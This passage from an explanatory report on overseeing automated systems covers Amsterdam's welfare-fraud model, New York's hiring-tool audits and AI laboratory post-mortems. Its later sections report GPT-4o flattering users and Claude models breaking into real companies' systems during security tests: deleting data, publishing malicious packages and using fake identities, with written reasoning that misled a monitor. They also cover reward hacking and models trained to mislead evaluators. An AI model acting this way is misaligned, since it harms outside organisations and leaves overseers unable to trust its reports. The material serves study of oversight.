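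Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,300 applications, depending on which of the reported dates for the pilot are right. That would have been about enough to answer the question, but the extra applicants would have faced real investigations during the test.

Under the same assumptions, 55 of every 100 wrong flags concerned women, an imbalance too slight for an employee with the checklist to notice. The city found the gap because it had planned to count errors by group both before and during the pilot.

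### The welfare recipients' objection

In autumn 2021 city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

Some of the council's objections concerned the design. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the developers removed age and other variables. Its main objection was that scoring everyone who applied for welfare infringed their fundamental rights. It wrote that this was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

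At a fraud rate of 3%, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had caught every one, the other 361 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could fairly reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt.

Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased Smart Check would not have resolved the council's main objection, because the city would still have run every applicant's income, assets and housing records through a risk model. Testing for bias cannot show whether a system's purpose justifies that intrusion. That is a political question, and a city could reject a flawless model or accept a flawed one because it improves on a worse process.

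Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised both kinds of objection. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, where bias would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That model could use similar data and make similar errors, but an error might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigator's visit.

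The elected city council had little chance to debate the project's purpose before the pilot. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the advisory system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

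### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He had required that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping the pilot. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. In April 2024 the city council agreed not to extend or develop the model further. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

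On one reading, oversight worked, because the city set conditions, tested the model on live cases, found that it failed and stopped after 1,582 applications. The person who received the results had the power to act on them and did. The officials in charge of Robodebt, by contrast, kept an unlawful rule running for years after their own lawyers had questioned it.

De Zwart and van der Vliet draw the opposite lesson. They think the failure was predictable and the aim was wrong from the start, so careful testing only made a bad idea look respectable. IJmker adds that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city thought was justified, and that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in need.

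Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects to both conclusions. Stopping the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's analysis had found biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people should hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

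Berkers is right that certainty was the wrong test. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the data commission that the city consulted, points out that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. A better test would have been whether the model treated people more fairly than caseworkers did, but the pilot's design made that hard to answer. Stopping was still reasonable on the evidence the city had. Lighthouse Reports found no clear gain in accuracy to justify the additional investigations, and more testing would have subjected more people to them. The objection to the model's purpose doesn't depend on these results. Settling it in 2021, when the Participation Council first raised it, would have wasted less work than settling it after the city had built the model.

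### New York's audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam chose to test its model. Its welfare department would probably have learned little from a test designed only to satisfy a rule. New York City, by contrast, has barred employers since July 2023 from screening people with AI without a bias audit, as Lighthouse Reports notes. The law, Local Law 144, requires an independent audit no more than a year before the tool is used, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates.

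The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. This ratio resembles the first of Amsterdam's four measures. It doesn't use any record of who would have done the job well, so it cannot show how many good candidates the tool rejected. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and go on using the tool.

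Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers, whose reports are missing, did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Human involvement can remove the duty to audit the design,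 much as a real review at Uber removed a driver's right to an explanation of the software.

Firms have reasons to read the definition in their own favor. A poor ratio on a public website could help a rejected candidate who sues, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. As a result, the firms that report are mainly those that expect good results or are unusually cautious, and even they don't have to change their tools.

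In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had relied largely on complaints, and it received two complaints in two years. Candidates often cannot tell that software has scored them. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

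The law was still in force at the time of the audit, and the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections could find more missing reports, but inspectors will still have to find out how much weight each employer gives a score. Requiring employers to register every scoring tool, including those they consider exempt, would give inspectors a list to start from.

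## Two post-mortems from AI laboratories: GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's tests on live networks

AI companies test their models before release, and two have published detailed accounts of problems their tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies reported on themselves and chose what to publish. Their admissions of error are fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing its own mistakes, but outsiders can check few of their explanations.

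### How ratings become a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. (Sycophancy is the usual term for flattery and undue agreement by an AI.) Staff first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses.
2. Reward signals score each response. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it.
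3. OpenAI adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a second model that predicts how people would rate a new answer, then use its predictions as the reward signal. Each rating is a form of output oversight because it judges one answer, but through training it also affects the answers that everyone else gets.

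Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The developer's main signal scores the candid answer higher, but users rate the flattering one higher.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Users' ratings | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Total if ratings count for 30% | 0.770 | 0.745 |
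| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.750 | 0.775 |

The flattering answer wins once ratings count for more than 40% of the total. Its lead is small, but training can turn a small lead into a strong habit. In a textbook version of the method, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. If the flattering answer leads by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{odds of flattery after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

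Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the model initially flattered half of the people with flawed plans. With ratings at 30%, $\Delta$ is −0.025 and the trained model flatters 8% of them. With ratings at 50% and the same user tastes, $\Delta$ is +0.025 and the trained model flatters 92% of them.

No single user can see this happen. If 1,000 people submit plans and 300 of the plans are good, a model that praises every plan is right 300 times, and many of the other 700 people will be pleased too. To detect it, someone would have to submit plans already known to be bad and count how often the model praised them.

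### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

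This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company published neither the weights for the signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the clicks contributed.

The resulting model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy.

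The A/B tests were design oversight, since they judged the model by statistics over many answers. But they measured thumbs-up clicks, which answers users preferred and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn clicks should do well on a test that counts clicks, whether or not its answers are good for people. Similarly, the health-needs score passed its makers' test because they checked how well it predicted cost.

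OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". It doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it's unclear whether their unease should have been enough to stop the launch. The lack of a test for sycophancy is a clearer mistake, because the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

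The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try certain models early and announce even subtle updates. It changed the training as well. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, cites OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, which describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

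### Flattery in 2026

Language models still tend to side with the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The measure has limits, since a user may be leaning the right way and deserve the support.

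The same researchers ran an experiment with 1,500 people. Participants rated a deliberately more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, which complicates the idea that users want flattery. The ordinary chatbot also moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot, apparently because it gave them useful information. The more flattering version did not push people to extremes, but it largely lost this moderating effect.

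Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the source of the problem in people's ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. In one, Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with the rest tied. The gap was similar in another dataset and only 1.5 percentage points in the third. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

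Whether people prefer agreeable answers also depends on how they are asked. When a user made an invalid moral claim, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while raters in a project designed to study diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These findings weaken the claim that people reward flattery in every setting. They don't rule out OpenAI's account, because the data did not include clicks from ChatGPT users and training can amplify a weak preference.

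Memory may now matter more than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A company that tests its model only with anonymous questions would miss this effect.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

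Anthropic's problem also came partly from the conditions in which the model was used. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The purpose is to learn how dangerous the model could be, so Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

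Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in exercises built by Irregular, a partner firm. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | As part of the exercise |
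| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took and deleted user data | As real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | As simulated |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's system, then stopped | As simulated, until it concluded that the system was real |

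Anthropic found the fault by searching its own records; no configuration check had uncovered it, and no victim had reported it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three of the incidents by 24 July. The search covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

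The search missed January's Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also reported the delay in finding the January case.

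The evidence had been in Anthropic's files all along. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six. Checking the configuration doesn't depend on which transcripts are sampled. Staff at either company could have found the fault before any model did by testing for an open connection before the exercises started.

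### The open connection and the models' conduct

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The set-up had other faults too. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable. It then tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

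None of this explains why models kept going when the signs suggested that the systems were real. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that judgement. Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, and further tests suggested that this reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

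The tests of Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident itself. Anthropic also altered the evidence at points in the transcript and restarted the model from there. In replays from just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs.

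Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Further proof that the target was a real company made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already treated it as one. The model continued to access the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. When Anthropic added a notice from the company that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of those replays involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore needed to be told what it was allowed to access, and telling it more clearly what was real would have helped little.

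These replays are imperfect evidence because they start partway through a transcript, so the model may be continuing what it has already done, and because Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify most of the results. But a separate case supports the conclusion that the open connection was not the whole problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic later judged the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code.

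Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it regrets one decision. A few of its training exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Staff suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, so they trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of conduct, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

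OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o. Both companies had weak evidence of a problem and clear evidence that people liked the product, and both chose what people liked. Anthropic's two versions also differed in that the released one was trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. A later experiment isolates the effect a little better. A version with more of the conduct exercises scored 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

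### A monitor that believed the model's explanation

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have detected the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had missed actions because the model repeatedly explained that everything was simulated. Doctors in the diagnostic studies also had trouble rejecting wrong advice that came with a convincing explanation.

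Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case, though. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have someone review the cases where the results differ.

Anthropic has since added software that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic says the software reliably catches the behaviour in the first three incidents the company found. But Anthropic built it in response to those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

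Anthropic also changed how tests are set up. It now asks partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. Partners must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "you do not have internet access". If a model finds an open connection, the instruction still makes sense, but the factual statement becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

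Anthropic has expanded the training exercises it had left out of Mythos 5 and added a misconfigured test to its pre-release checks. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of 150 runs each. Those rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the testing software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these runs.

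### Approval in one case, records in the other

People's judgements of single answers helped to create GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI trained the model on them and then used similar judgements to decide whether it was ready. At Anthropic, nobody was judging the models' actions as they happened. Saved transcripts later showed that the internet connection was open, which was a fault in the conditions of use. South Wales Police could not have checked its facial recognition system in this way, because it had kept no record of the people who walked past without triggering an alert.

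The transcripts were better evidence of what the models did than of why they did it. They clearly showed that a model had reached an outside system. But Anthropic misjudged the models' conduct when it took their reasoning at face value, and it corrected the mistake only by rerunning the models many times under changed conditions.

OpenAI noticed its fault within three days of starting the rollout, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. Millions of people read a flattering chatbot's replies and some of them complain, but a security test may run for 34 hours without anyone watching, and the people it harms may not notice either. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first group of incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

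A laboratory's silence about such incidents is therefore weak evidence that it has had none. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

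## Using AI to help people judge AI outputs

OpenAI believes that GPT-4o began flattering users partly because training rewarded answers that users liked. Rewarding approval causes another problem when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer that looks right then earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes answers like it more common.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they cannot easily judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help with the judging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it.

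### Training on what reviewers accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
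- In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For reading, these were models that predicted people's judgements. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could score the evaluators before and after the training.

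| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

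After training, the models got barely more answers right, but the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59% to 35%. This share is $s$ in the break-even formula for human review.

The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its faulty programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

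Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The reward model never saw the reading passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good, whether or not the answers were correct.

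When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about what happens when a judge lacks the information to check an answer, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models got more answers right, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

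### A critic that points out flaws

A critic model reads a question and an answer and lists possible faults for a reviewer to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe one that OpenAI built, called CriticGPT. One of their examples shows how it helps:

1. A user asks for a program that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir".
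2. ChatGPT writes a program that checks whether the file's address starts with "/safedir".
3. The critic quotes that line and warns that a folder with a similar name would also pass.
4. The reviewer can now try a file in "/safedir-private" and see whether the program opens it.

The reviewer no longer has to find the flaw, only to check a specific claim about one line.

To train the critic, OpenAI needed code with known flaws, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had changed. They then rated the critic's comments, knowing which bug it should have found. Without that knowledge, they might have rewarded criticism that sounded expert but missed the bug, and the critic would have learned to mislead them.

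CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. A person had already noticed each of those errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well CriticGPT finds errors that people miss. Better evidence is that it found hundreds of errors in training answers that people had rated "flawless".

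The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial issues, especially in longer critiques. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, because they often deleted its comments.

That filtering matters most when faulty programs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer who defers to the critic, as many doctors defer to diagnostic software, would reject 40 faulty programs and 95 sound ones.

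### Two models arguing before a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. A judge might want to know whether a company's ordinary business became more profitable last year, without reading its 200-page report:

1. One model argues that it did and quotes the report: profit rose from €10 million to €12 million.
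2. The other argues that it didn't and quotes a footnote: €5 million of the €12 million came from selling an office building.
3. Each model replies to the other's argument.
4. The judge looks up the footnote, finds that it is accurate and decides that ordinary profit fell to €7 million.

Debate relies on the hope that, between equally capable opponents, a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments in 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

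Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this condition makes the single adviser a weak baseline. In some of the experiments most favourable to debate, including one by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could also read a story hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the story, which suggests that debate had helped partly by bringing out evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.

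Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge with access to everything decided whether the solution was right. Neither model had to argue for a position other than its own. Using five combinations of models, the researchers compared debate with letting the judge hear only from the model that wrote the solution.

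In three of the combinations, debate raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights recognising correct and wrong solutions equally. The judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Debate made no difference in the other two combinations. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic's opinion. A review of the judge's correct verdicts in one of these combinations found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it spots wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks less when it has one.

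A single independent critique worked as well as a full debate, so rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Adding a second adviser that also argued for its own solution did not close the gap in the combinations the researchers tested.

Debate has also helped people somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the experiment with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

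The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people took part in the debate experiment, so the margin of error around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%. A difference as large as the final 9 points between debate and the single adviser would arise by chance about one time in four. Combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight did better, at 65.3%.

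Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge may do better if the models cooperate instead of arguing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, and the weakest judges scored 6.3% higher than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3% lower. This result comes from a single pair of models.

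### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A reviewer can also check how a model reached its answer. Imagine that a bank lets a new repayment take up at most half of what a customer has left each month. A customer earns €3,000, pays €1,200 in rent and €500 on other debts, and wants a loan with repayments of €600. An AI model writes:

1. The customer earns €3,000 a month.
2. After rent, €1,800 is left.
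3. Half of that is €900.
4. The repayment of €600 is below €900, so the bank can approve the loan.

The conclusion is right, because the true limit is €650, but the model left out the other debts in step 2. A reviewer who checks only the conclusion accepts it, and if the bank uses that verdict for training, it rewards the model for ignoring debts. The next customer in the same position might ask for repayments of €800 and get a loan they can't afford. A reviewer who marks each step would reject step 2.

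Reviewing the steps in one answer is still output oversight, because the steps are part of that answer. Deciding that training should reward correct steps, however, is design oversight.

Checking more steps makes a false alarm more likely. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will find fault with 33% of flawless 20-step answers, if the mistakes are independent. Written steps can also mislead a reviewer, as when Claude Mythos 5's explanations led Anthropic's monitoring software to overlook its attacks.

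### When the model is much stronger than its judge

The point of these aids is to supervise models that are more capable than the reviewer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success changes as that gap grows. They had models of different strengths play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They then rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

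$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins 1 game in 11. A model's rating at one game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers fitted lines relating the two and used them to estimate how overseers would do against a model 400 points above them in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
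|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the others. All the estimates fall further as the gap widens.

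The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

These figures are extrapolations from simple games in which the researchers told models to deceive, so they are not forecasts for a real laboratory. The results for each game may be more useful. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, so improving the judge should help. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot.

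A judge can also fall behind during training, because the model improves and the judge doesn't. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In another it also read a critique by a copy of the model that earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not in this training.

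Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, which is called reward hacking. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Reward hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge, but letting the model reply to the critique made up for this.

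The critic helped only after the researchers limited its critiques to at most 150 words. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Since well over half of the solutions were probably correct, it must have persuaded the judge to reject many good ones. The limit stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors in full. The researchers could not have detected the failure from a single verdict, because a judge can reasonably side with a critic. They saw it in the critic's win rate over many problems and fixed it by changing the training rules. Using the critic to oversee outputs therefore also required overseeing the design of its training.

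### Models that follow the grader

Even a judge that catches every error sees only what the model produces, and a model can give the right answer because it has worked out what its grader rewards. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.) Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It looks the same as doing what the developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created situations where the two conflict:

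1. They generated thousands of fictional documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, so that it came to believe them.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
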